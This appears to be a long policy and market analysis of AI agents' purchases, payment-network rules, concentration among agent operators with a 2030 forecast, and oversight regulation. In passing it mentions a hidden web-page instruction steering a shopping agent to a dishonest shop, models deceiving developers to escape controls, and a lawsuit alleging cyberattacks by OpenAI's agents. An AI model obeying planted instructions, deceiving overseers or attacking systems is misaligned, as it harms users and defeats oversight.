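In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic messages, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it, although no court had found the publication illegal. WikiLeaks estimated that the cut-off destroyed 95% of its revenue. An Icelandic payment company that had processed the donations lost a court case over its refusal to continue, but Iceland's Supreme Court did not settle the matter until April 2013.

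In July 2025, Valve removed some adult games from Steam under pressure from payment companies. Itch.io, a site for independent games, then hid its adult titles from searches, more than 20,000 according to Notebookcheck. Many were lawful. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or demanded any restriction. Mastercard said it allows all lawful purchases and only requires shops to have controls against unlawful ones.

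Valve replied that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on illegal and brand-damaging sales, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Both accounts could be true. The rule covers any sale that Mastercard, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", thinks may damage its reputation. A processor that risks a $200,000 charge under such a vague rule has good reason to refuse lawful games even if Mastercard hasn't asked it to. Mastercard's defence would be stronger if the rule covered only unlawful sales.

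Broad bans can also leave customers with worse choices. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that card companies refused to serve regulated online pharmacies that require a prescription, while rogue pharmacies got accounts by lying about what they sold.

The American government is now also pushing in the other direction. In March 2026 the FTC's chairman warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard against refusing customers for their political or religious views, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026) reports. In his letter to Visa, he added that the company must not tolerate such refusals by the banks on its network, according to Payments Dive.

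Mastercard has since softened its enforcement in at least one industry. In May 2026 it reminded banks that it would investigate shops selling vaping products without the required US authorisation. After trade groups complained, Mastercard's general counsel, Hall (2026), replied in July that the company was still allowing lawful sales and would pause any fines to give banks more time.

### One purchase by an agent

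Card rules were written mainly to control sellers, whereas a shopping agent acts for the buyer. Several companies have therefore designed ways for shops and banks to check that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. Google published one of the most detailed, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user has authorised.

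Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a USB-C charger for less than $30, and the agent finds one for $25. The shop's software commits the shop to that offer by signing a cart that lists the exact model, the price and the delivery details. The user's phone then shows the cart on a screen that the agent does not control. When the user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, the phone signs the cart with a private key stored in its hardware.

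A digital wallet then supplies a token in place of the card number, so the agent never needs to see the number. The user's bank receives a separate record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can approve the payment, decline it or ask the user for further proof of identity.

A user who will not be there to approve the cart can sign an instruction in advance, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The protocol's original version has these three records:

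| Mandate | Who signs | Who relies on it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | User, in advance | Agent and shop | What the user wants, with limits on price and time |
| Cart | Shop, then the user if present | Shop and its payment processor | The exact items, price and delivery details |
| Payment | User | Card network and user's bank | The amount, the agent's involvement and whether the user was present |

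Suppose the agent buys a charger with the wrong plug. If the user approved a cart that named the model, the signed cart is good evidence that the user agreed to it, and the user will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the user signed only the advance instruction, the records show that the agent departed from it. But the shop delivered what the agent ordered, so it has a reasonable claim to keep the money. The company that made the agent is not one of the five parties to a card payment, and AP2 itself does not require it to pay.

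US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but the limit does not cover purchases by someone the cardholder has authorised to use the card, and a bank could argue that the user authorised the agent. A hidden instruction on a web page could also steer the agent to an overpriced charger from a dishonest shop, and every signature would still be valid. The $30 limit would then protect the user better than the signatures.

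OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025, is simpler. The user approves the purchase in ChatGPT, and the shop receives a token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop remains the seller and handles refunds. An investigator would have to rely more on OpenAI's record of what the user approved, because the protocol's first version did not require a separate signature from the user's device.

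In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme for purchases by AI agents. Both give an agent its own token linked to the user's card, and Mastercard requires agents to be registered and verified first. A network or bank can therefore cut off one agent without cancelling the card. This lets the networks enforce rules on the buyer's side, as they already do with sellers.

### How much agents buy this way

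The public figures for these schemes are small and old. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. Visa's network processes roughly 700 million payments a day. Visa also predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, which has now begun. OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT started with American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, but in March 2026 OpenAI let retailers use their own checkouts instead.

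Agents have certainly bought far more than those figures suggest, because they do not need a special protocol. A Dot can buy something through an account its user has connected, and the shop charges the card on file. A browser agent can type in the card number. In both cases the purchase may appear on the network as an ordinary one by the cardholder, so the network cannot apply rules for agents or count agents' purchases.

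Some agents pay without cards. In 2025, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a protocol called x402 that lets software pay for data or computing with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Fees can be low enough for payments of less than a cent. No bank has to approve a payment, and the payer has no bank to reverse a wrong one. Circle, which issues one of the main stablecoins, still has some control because it can freeze the tokens held at a particular address.

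For ordinary shopping, though, most purchases by agents probably still go through Visa or Mastercard, no matter which company runs the agent. Shops already accept cards, and JPMorgan and other banks are refusing to let outside agents pay directly from customers' accounts.

### Why the networks became both concentrated and strict

A card is more useful when more shops accept it, and shops want to accept the cards that most customers carry. This favours a few large networks, and more than 14,000 financial institutions now take part in Visa's. Shops have objected to card fees for decades. In *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*, Adams (2026) reports that retailers' lobbyists attacked a settlement over the fees within hours after a judge approved it in June.

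The rules are strict partly because of concentration, but also because weak rules could cost the banks money. When a shop cheats its customers, the shop's bank may have to repay them, and the customers' banks have to deal with the disputes. Each bank therefore wants the others to screen their shops properly. Banks also owned Visa and Mastercard until the networks sold shares to the public in the 2000s, so they had a large part in writing the rules.

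Agent gateways and brokers have no comparable system. If a broker passes on an email in which an agent reveals a customer's medical history, no shared rule determines whether the broker, the model developer or the company using the agent must pay. A single company could run most of the action layer and still have little reason to police it strictly. Shared rules on who pays for agents' mistakes would probably encourage strict policing more than concentration would.

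More competition does not have to weaken the rules. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US law has required debit cards to work on at least two unrelated networks, and banks remain responsible for the shops they serve whichever network carries the payment. A bill that the White House supports would extend the requirement to credit cards from major banks, according to PYMNTS's *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act* (2026). The bill might not change much, since the Justice Department alleged in 2024 that Visa still carried more than 60% of US debit payments even with the debit requirement in place.

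### How many actions involve a payment

Payments are probably a very small share of what agents do, since much of their work is programming, which seldom involves buying anything. About 8% of the servers in Stein's collection could carry out payments, but that figure measures what tools can do, not how often agents use them.

Even a shopping task consists mostly of searching and comparing. If one task in 20 ended in a purchase and the average task took 20 actions, payments would be one action in 400, or 0.25%. If one task in ten did and the average task took only ten actions, the share would be 1%. No one has measured either number, but for the share to be much above 1%, agents would have to spend far more of their time shopping than the available data suggest.

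These actions are few but important, because they can cost people money immediately. But an agent can delete a company's files, send a defamatory email or copy a password without paying for anything, and the card networks would have no record of it.

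## A forecast of who will control the action layer by 2030

Model developers, cloud providers and independent brokers are likely to do best in different kinds of work, so a forecast needs a separate question for each kind. The questions have to be precise enough to answer with data available in 2030.

### Four questions for the end of 2029

This section forecasts which kind of operator will run the harness, grant permission and hold the credentials for most agent actions in the last three months of 2029. A kind of operator controls a segment if it does at least two of these three jobs for more than half of the segment's actions. If none does, the outcome is mixed.

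The earlier rule, which classifies a product by the model or cloud it requires, needs a few additions. A harness on a programmer's computer counts for the model developers if one of them supplies it for use with its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. So does a consumer assistant whose user cannot change the model. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, offers several developers' models but requires an account with Microsoft's GitHub, so it counts for the cloud providers. Makers of independent harnesses count with the brokers. Agents that a company builds for itself, or that a shop runs on its own website, count for no group and make a mixed outcome more likely.

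| Segment | What to count | Data that could settle it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Commands, file edits and tool calls | Surveys of programmers; counts of public code | Private code |
| Company workflows | Tool calls in office work | Surveys of companies; figures that regulators demand from suppliers | Few suppliers publish counts |
| Consumer assistants | Actions in connected accounts and on websites | Developers' user figures; market research on app use | Users are easier to count than actions |
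| Purchases | Completed orders | Card networks' agent tokens; large shops' records | Orders that look like the customer's own |

Coding has the best data. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and Stack Overflow could ask programmers in a future edition which agent does most of their work. Data on company workflows may depend on regulators. In November 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) sent out a questionnaire about how cloud developers use identity and access management, the systems that grant permission. If the figures are still missing in mid-2030, a small panel of analysts could decide the forecast's outcome by majority vote.

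### Why companies absorb the product next to theirs

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) describes how a company can enter a market without a better product by adding its own version to something its customers already use. In 1998, RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software. Microsoft then included its own media player in Windows, and RealNetworks rapidly lost share even though Microsoft's player offered no major improvement.

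An example shows how this could happen to a broker. Suppose an independent gateway is worth $30,000 a year to a company and costs $10,000, for a net gain of $20,000. The company's cloud provider then adds a slightly worse gateway, worth $25,000, to the existing contract at no extra charge. Switching would gain the company another $5,000 a year. If the move costs $12,000, it takes almost two and a half years to pay off, so the company may well stay where it is. A company choosing its first gateway has no moving cost, so it would take the cloud provider's. Bundling therefore wins new customers first, and most customers in the market for agents are still new.

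The pressure is stronger when customers cannot buy the main product without the add-on. Few action services work that way now. Anthropic, for example, also sells access to Claude without its harness.

Software companies have been adding features for decades, and the book chapter *When Bigger Is Better* notes that software platforms have grown steadily and substantially in lines of code. But *Managing Platform Ecosystems* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) found that bundling outside developers' improvements into a platform early drives those developers away, while bundling them late slows the platform's growth. A model developer that copied every popular tool within weeks would soon have fewer companies building tools for its agents.

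Switching suppliers can remain difficult under an open standard. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) points out that a shared protocol lets another system read an agent's request but does not transfer the agent's reputation or its user's permission. A company that changes suppliers may therefore have to renew its employees' authorisations, even if every service uses MCP.

Multi-homing, or using several platforms at once, works against concentration. Eisenmann and colleagues expect few platforms to survive where users benefit from each other's presence, using several platforms is burdensome, and users want much the same thing. Consumer assistants meet the last two conditions fairly well, because few people want to connect their email and calendar to three agents. Companies have more varied needs and more staff to manage several suppliers. Using several clouds may also be getting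 easier. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon took steps on compatibility and on the fees they charge UK customers for moving data out. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the CMA expects these steps to leave more scope for multi-homing.

An open standard also affects where companies can make money. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that when one layer of a product becomes standard and interchangeable, profit tends to move to a neighbouring layer where products still differ. After IBM built its personal computer from parts that others could buy, much of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the processor. MCP standardises the connections between agents and tools, so profit is more likely to come from harnesses, permissions and hosting. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), a thesis on online platforms, similarly concludes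 that if AI assistants let buyers find sellers directly, an intermediary can no longer rely on access fees and has to sell a service that customers cannot provide for themselves.

The same reasoning applies to models. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers offering the best-quality model at some price rose from two to eight over three years. If models become interchangeable, their developers will have even more reason to sell the harness, memory and connections with them.

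### Measuring concentration

With s for each company's market share, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from the earlier sections is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index rises to 0.52, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. Dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which is four in the first case and about two in the second. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated, a stricter threshold than the 0.25 that Sohail used for MCP hosts.

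An open protocol can coexist with concentrated hosting. Suppose 1,000 companies publish MCP servers and each receives 0.1% of agents' calls. The index for publishers is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001, which is almost perfectly dispersed. But these companies rent their hosting from 13 firms, of which one has 60% of the calls, another 20%, another 10%, and the remaining ten 1% each:

0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.411

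Hosting is then as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equally sized firms. Publishers could all move to another host without changing the protocol, but until they did, one firm could cut off 60% of all calls. The index measures only market shares at one moment, so a forecast has to consider separately how easily customers can switch.

### Ten earlier markets

| Market | How concentrated | How fast | Who won | Main reason |
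|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Index near 1 on iPhones; one leading store on most Android phones | About 5 years | Apple and Google | They supplied the operating system and the default store |
| Personal-computer programs | No dominant store | Not in over 40 years | No one | People could already install what they liked |
| Streaming media players | RealNetworks' share alone gave over 0.81 in 1998 | A few years to displace it | Microsoft | Windows included a player |
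| Social-network apps | Each network controls its own data | 7 years at Facebook | The networks | Apps had no other source |
| US bank data | One leading broker, Plaid | 7 years to reach 11,000 banks | Plaid, though banks can charge it | Its connections were hard to rebuild |
| UK bank data | Several licensed firms | About 6 years to reach 10 million users | Licensed intermediaries | The law required banks to admit them |
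| API management | Several suppliers | Two big sales in 2016–18 | Larger software companies, by purchase | They already sold to the same customers |
| Business texting | One large independent firm and several rivals | 8 years from founding to stock-market listing | Twilio | One connection replaced many phone companies |
| Email hosting | About 0.08 for popular domains | Leaders gained 1.3 points a year in 2017–21 | Google and Microsoft lead | Running a server is inconvenient |
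| Card payments | Visa's share alone gives over 0.36 in US debit | Decades | Networks that banks once owned | Shops and customers wanted the same cards |

In three of these markets (phone apps, streaming and email), companies that already had a related product took the lead by offering the new one alongside it. Independent intermediaries led in three others (US bank data, UK bank data and business texting). In the remaining four, the lead went to destination services, jointly owned networks, buyers of independent firms, or no one.

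That suggests a starting point of about a third each for bundling, independence and some other arrangement, but ten cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even in a random sample, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The ten are also famous cases, which biases the sample towards markets where someone won or lost dramatically. They also overlap, since Google appears in several and Visa tried to buy the leading firm in another.

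Eisenmann and colleagues list 42 more cases of bundled entry. In 2010 they judged that the newcomer had largely displaced the existing company in 4, gained a place beside it in 30, and failed or done poorly in 8. Entry therefore succeeded in 81% of cases but largely displaced the existing company in only about 10%. The researchers were looking for illustrations and warn that they did not assemble the cases rigorously. Some of their classifications were also premature. They listed Google's Chrome as coexisting with Internet Explorer, which Chrome later overtook, and they listed Blockbuster as a successful entrant against Netflix two months before Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy.

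Plaid and Twilio were valuable partly because no common standard connected thousands of banks or phone companies. For agents, MCP provides much of that connection for free, so brokers' chances should be well below a third. Most of the changes in the table also took longer than the three years this forecast covers, which makes a mixed outcome more likely wherever no group leads today.

### What the 2026 data show

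In coding, developers are ahead by one measure. Amplifying (2026), a research firm, attributed 225.8 million public commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests on GitHub to specific agents. Claude Code accounted for 83%, which by itself gives an index of 0.69. The comparison is uneven because Amplifying counts OpenAI's Codex in pull requests, each of which can contain many commits. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) avoids this problem with a smaller count of 1,805 recent pull requests. Of these, 21% carried some agent's mark and 19.4% carried Claude Code's, or about 92% of those marked. Both counts miss private code and agents that leave no mark, and they may overstate Claude Code's share because it signs its work by default.

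The market looks more divided in surveys. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, found that the share of developers using GitHub Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Cursor fell from 18% to 12% in about half a year, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, reached 7%. These figures are not market shares, because programmers can use several tools, but they show that a lead in coding can disappear well before 2029.

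The most widely quoted figure for consumer assistants comes from the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a summary of the French competition regulator's July 2026 opinion, which reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market. Equal shares would put the index at 0.235, and unequal shares would make it higher. The regulator took the figure from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, according to PPC Land, and its definition of an agent includes products such as ChatGPT that people use mainly for conversation. The figure is therefore good evidence of which companies have the users, but weaker evidence of which ones carry out the actions.

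New consumer agents are also coming mostly from companies with their own models. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. It lists 29 Google products, including Gmail and Chrome, and 18 Microsoft products, including Windows and Word, that link to the companies' assistants. When Meta brought Muse to Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said it expected similar products in the coming months.

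No comparable count exists for company workflows. Microsoft probably has the strongest starting position, because many companies already manage their employees' access through Entra and work in its office software. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products the CMA is investigating. AWS is making a similar offer to companies that keep their data on its servers. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, says in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026) that AWS now thinks of agents as customers.

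Purchases are the hardest segment to predict from present use. PPC Land reports that a scan of more than 3 million websites in May 2026 found only 26 that had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for shopping agents. Shoppers using Walmart's early checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly bought at about a third of the rate of those who followed ordinary links to its website. Both findings suggest that shops will keep control of much of the checkout for now. But the French regulator says agents could send online shops 20% to 25% of their traffic by 2030, up from less than 5% today.

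### What regulators and other forecasters expect

Most published forecasts describe a danger without giving its probability. The French regulator finds that companies can enter the market fairly easily but struggle to grow, because established rivals have the users, the data and the default positions. It worries about control by a few companies but considers it too early to set out definitive scenarios. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA is similarly concerned that companies owning models, clouds or operating systems could use them to favour their own agents. Colville goes further and warns of a monopoly or oligopoly in personal agents.

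The OECD finds that the leading AI models change often and that open-source software lowers the cost of entry. But it also expects the risks from vertical integration (one company owning several stages of a business) to grow, and warns that common standards can favour a few companies. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, questions whether AI markets will follow the path of earlier digital platforms.

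*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) looks ahead to 2030 from the perspective of independent platforms. It describes Agentverse, an open platform for registering and finding agents. The main risk it identifies is that large cloud providers could build A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange tasks, so deeply into companies' systems that programmers never need an open platform. Because the paper promotes Agentverse, this warning is more credible than its optimistic claims about the platform.

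### Probabilities

These percentages are the author's judgement, starting from the earlier markets and adjusting for the evidence from 2026. No formula produced them.

| Segment | Developers | Clouds | Brokers | Mixed | Main reason for the leading outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 65% | 7% | 10% | 18% | Developers' own harnesses already produce most visible agent work |
| Company workflows | 15% | 35% | 10% | 40% | Companies use several models, clouds and applications |
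| Consumer assistants | 80% | 2% | 5% | 13% | One product holds the app, the memory and the accounts |
| Purchases | 50% | 2% | 8% | 40% | Shopping agents mostly come from the same developers |
| All actions together | 55% | 5% | 2% | 38% | Coding is probably the largest segment |

In coding, brokers get 10% because programmers can change tools in an afternoon and some already prefer a harness that works with any model. The cloud providers' 7% depends mainly on Copilot recovering. The result could be mixed if many companies ran downloadable models with their own harnesses.

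Cloud providers have a good chance of controlling company workflows because they count as controlling the segment if they handle permissions and credentials, even when a developer writes the agent's loop. But they would have to handle these for more than half of all actions, and business applications that run their own agents, such as those for sales or accounting, could easily keep their share below that. Developers have a 15% chance because some companies choose a hosted service that needs few engineers. Brokers have a 10% chance because the companies that most need one set of rules across several clouds are also the most able to build it themselves.

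The 13% chance of a mixed result among consumer assistants mostly reflects phones, because Apple could run the permissions on iPhones itself and let several companies supply the models. Cloud providers have almost no chance, since consumers don't choose a cloud, and brokers would need millions of people to look for a separate product.

For purchases, developers would usually run the harness and ask the user for approval, which is enough for them to count as in control even if a bank or shop holds the card details. The chance of a mixed outcome is large because shops could block outside agents and offer their own. Most of the brokers' 8% chance comes from the possibility that a payment company supplies both approval and credentials for many shops.

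The estimate for all actions depends on the size of each segment. Suppose coding makes up 50% of actions, company workflows 30%, and the two consumer segments together 20%. If developers handle 62%, 20% and 85% of these respectively, they handle 31% + 6% + 17% = 54% of all actions. This is just above half, so the chance that they reach a majority is only a little better than even.

No single group is likely to win all four segments. Only developers have a realistic chance, and their weakest segment is company workflows, where they have a 15% chance of winning. If they won there, they would probably be strong everywhere, but they could still lose purchases. Assuming a 55% chance that they would then win the other three segments, their chance of winning all four is about 8%.

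### How the forecast for developers could be wrong

The forecast assumes that developers will keep their users even as the best model keeps changing. The OECD found that models stay at the frontier of price and quality for only a few months. If the lead changed every four months, it would change about nine times before the end of 2029. Each time, people using a developer's own harness would have to choose between a weaker model and the trouble of switching harnesses, while people using an independent harness could select the new model. If 7% of the developers' users moved to independent harnesses each time and none returned, the developers' share would fall by almost half after nine changes.

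This is a serious argument, especially in coding, where users notice differences in quality quickly and have little stored with their supplier. But the lead has changed often for three years, so if the argument were right, tools that offer several models should have gained. Cursor and Copilot both offer several, and both declined in the JetBrains survey. OpenCode's growth is the main evidence for the argument. Developers can also catch up before many users leave, and those who leave often choose another developer's harness, which leaves developers' combined share unchanged.

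Regulation could also weaken the developers, though perhaps less than expected. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates, PPC Land reported. Orders like this help OpenAI compete with Meta but do much less for a broker, because the rivals that gain access are mostly other developers.

### Signs that would change the numbers

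In a consistent forecast, the possible rises and falls in a probability balance out when each is weighted by its chance of happening. For example, if there is a 20% chance of news that would lower a probability from 65% to 45%, the absence of that news should raise it to 70%, because 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 70 = 65. The chances and changes below are judgements too, and they follow this rule.

| Sign | Chance | Probability affected | If it happens | If it does not |
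|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, over half of programmers in a large survey mainly use a tool that offers several developers' models | 20% | Developers in coding, 65% | 45% | 70% |
| By the end of 2027, a survey finds that over half of large companies run most agents through a cloud provider's gateway | 20% | Clouds in workflows, 35% | 55% | 30% |
| By the end of 2027, the CMA orders Microsoft to open its business software to rival agents | 20% | Clouds in workflows, 35% | 31% | 36% |
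| By mid-2028, Apple controls agents' permissions on iPhones and lets users choose the model | 25% | Developers among consumer assistants, 80% | 68% | 84% |
| By mid-2028, two of the three largest assistants let users move memories and permissions to a rival | 25% | Developers among consumer assistants, 80% | 77% | 81% |
| By the end of 2027, a US court rules that Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service | 40% | Developers in purchases, 50% | 44% | 54% |

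The first news may come from the CMA, which must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The status would let the regulator impose rules on Microsoft but would not itself open any software to rivals. Because the CMA has already proposed the status, granting it should barely change the forecast. An order imposing such rules would change the forecast by only four points, because it would apply only in Britain unless Microsoft chose to follow it elsewhere.

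A ruling for Amazon would matter more if other big shops then banned agents too. A ban could be expensive for shops that get a fifth of their visitors from agents, so the ruling's effect may depend on how soon agent traffic reaches that level.

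## What regulators and auditors can require, and from whom

The EU, the UK and the United States have no general law that makes companies record what their AI agents do. Regulators have powers over particular kinds of company, such as developers of very large models or suppliers to banks. These powers often don't cover the company that runs an agent's harness or gateway.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What an overseer can get |
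|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Model developers | Documents, tests of the model, reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Companies that build or use the listed systems | Logs, and proof that a person can intervene |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Law | Platforms that the European Commission designates | Access for users and rivals, not agents' logs |
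| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Law, applied since January 2025 | Financial firms and their critical suppliers | Documents, audits and inspections |
| UK critical third parties regime | Law, but applies only to suppliers the Treasury designates | Designated suppliers | Information, tests and binding directions |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models | Published safety plans, incident reports |
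| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposed in Congress | Developers of very large models | Outside or government testing |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | An external auditor |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary | Anyone who adopts it | Common methods for identity and logging |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems with certain "high-risk" uses, such as hiring people or deciding who gets a loan. Suppose a French bank has an agent assess people's loan applications. The company that built the agent must make it log events automatically. That company and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand them. A person must be able to understand and override the agent's output, and to stop the agent. The bank must give this job to someone with the necessary training and authority.

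If the agent's calls go through a cloud provider's gateway, the cloud provider may hold part of the record without having these duties. The act addresses this by requiring a company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the builder the information and technical access it needs. This could apply to a broker such as Arcade, but suppliers of free, open-source tools are mostly exempt.

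These duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers change agents' models and harnesses every few months, so regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant design changes.

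Even in 2028, these duties would not apply to the online shop's refund agent, because refunds are not on the high-risk list. Ordinary coding, which is probably the largest part of agents' work, is not on the list either. The act does require AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, and according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendment did not postpone this requirement. The shop's customer can therefore find out that an agent handled the complaint, but the act gives no one a right to see the agent's log.

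Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

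The AI Office could use these powers to obtain agents' transcripts after a serious incident, but it would be checking whether the developer had managed its model's risks, not auditing one customer's agent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expanded the office's role. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would cover a product like OpenAI's Dots, but not an agent that an independent firm builds on Claude.

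### The EU's and UK's powers over large suppliers

The Digital Markets Act covers both virtual assistants and cloud computing. A service normally comes under it if the owner is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The European Commission can also designate a service that falls short of these numbers. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. In January 2026 it began working out how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android phone features that Google's own assistant uses.

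The act protects competition, so its main effect on agents would be to let users choose among them and take their data with them when they switch. That could help auditors, because a user who can export an agent's history can give it to someone else to check. But if users spread their agents over more companies, auditors also have to collect records from more places.

DORA gives more access to suppliers' records, but only in finance. A bank's contract with a supplier that supports an important function must let the bank and its regulators inspect and audit that supplier. If the French bank sent customers' payments through a broker, it would need this right from the broker, however few employees the broker had.

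EU financial regulators also supervise the most critical suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can demand these suppliers' documents and inspect their premises. A supplier that refuses can owe up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $184 billion in annual revenue, about the size of AWS, that would be up to $5 million a day, or around $900 million over six months.

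Under DORA, regulators who find a problem can only recommend that the supplier fix it. If the supplier does not, national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using the service. A bank that runs most of its systems on one cloud would struggle to do that quickly, so a large cloud provider may doubt that the authorities would order it. DORA aims to prevent outages and security failures, so a regulator could use it to check whether AWS protects a bank's gateway logs, but would have a weaker case for using it to ask whether the bank's agent treated a customer fairly.

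The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with stronger powers over each company it covers. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can set rules for a designated supplier and give it binding directions. The regime started in January 2025, but it applies only to companies the Treasury designates. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

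### American state laws and the suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents.

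Few everyday mistakes by agents would count as incidents. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Under California's SB 53, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so no one would have to notify the state if a finance agent sent $50,000 to the wrong supplier.

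A lawsuit can go further than these reports. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety work.

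No court has ruled on this. If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over relevant documents and have its staff testify under oath. That would give California evidence that OpenAI would not publish voluntarily, but it would take a long time, and a court can only order a company to produce records that it kept.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

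Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require the least. Independent organisations would check developers, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an earlier version from July covered anyone who had trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defined catastrophic risk as a material contribution, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

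Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model and would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also require developers to maintain set levels of human oversight. The sponsors published an outline in November and are still seeking comments on the text. Their plan includes incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

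All three bills focus on companies that train advanced models. They could cover Amazon if it trains a large enough model, but running AgentCore's gateway probably wouldn't be enough. A broker that trains no models would probably have no obligations under them.

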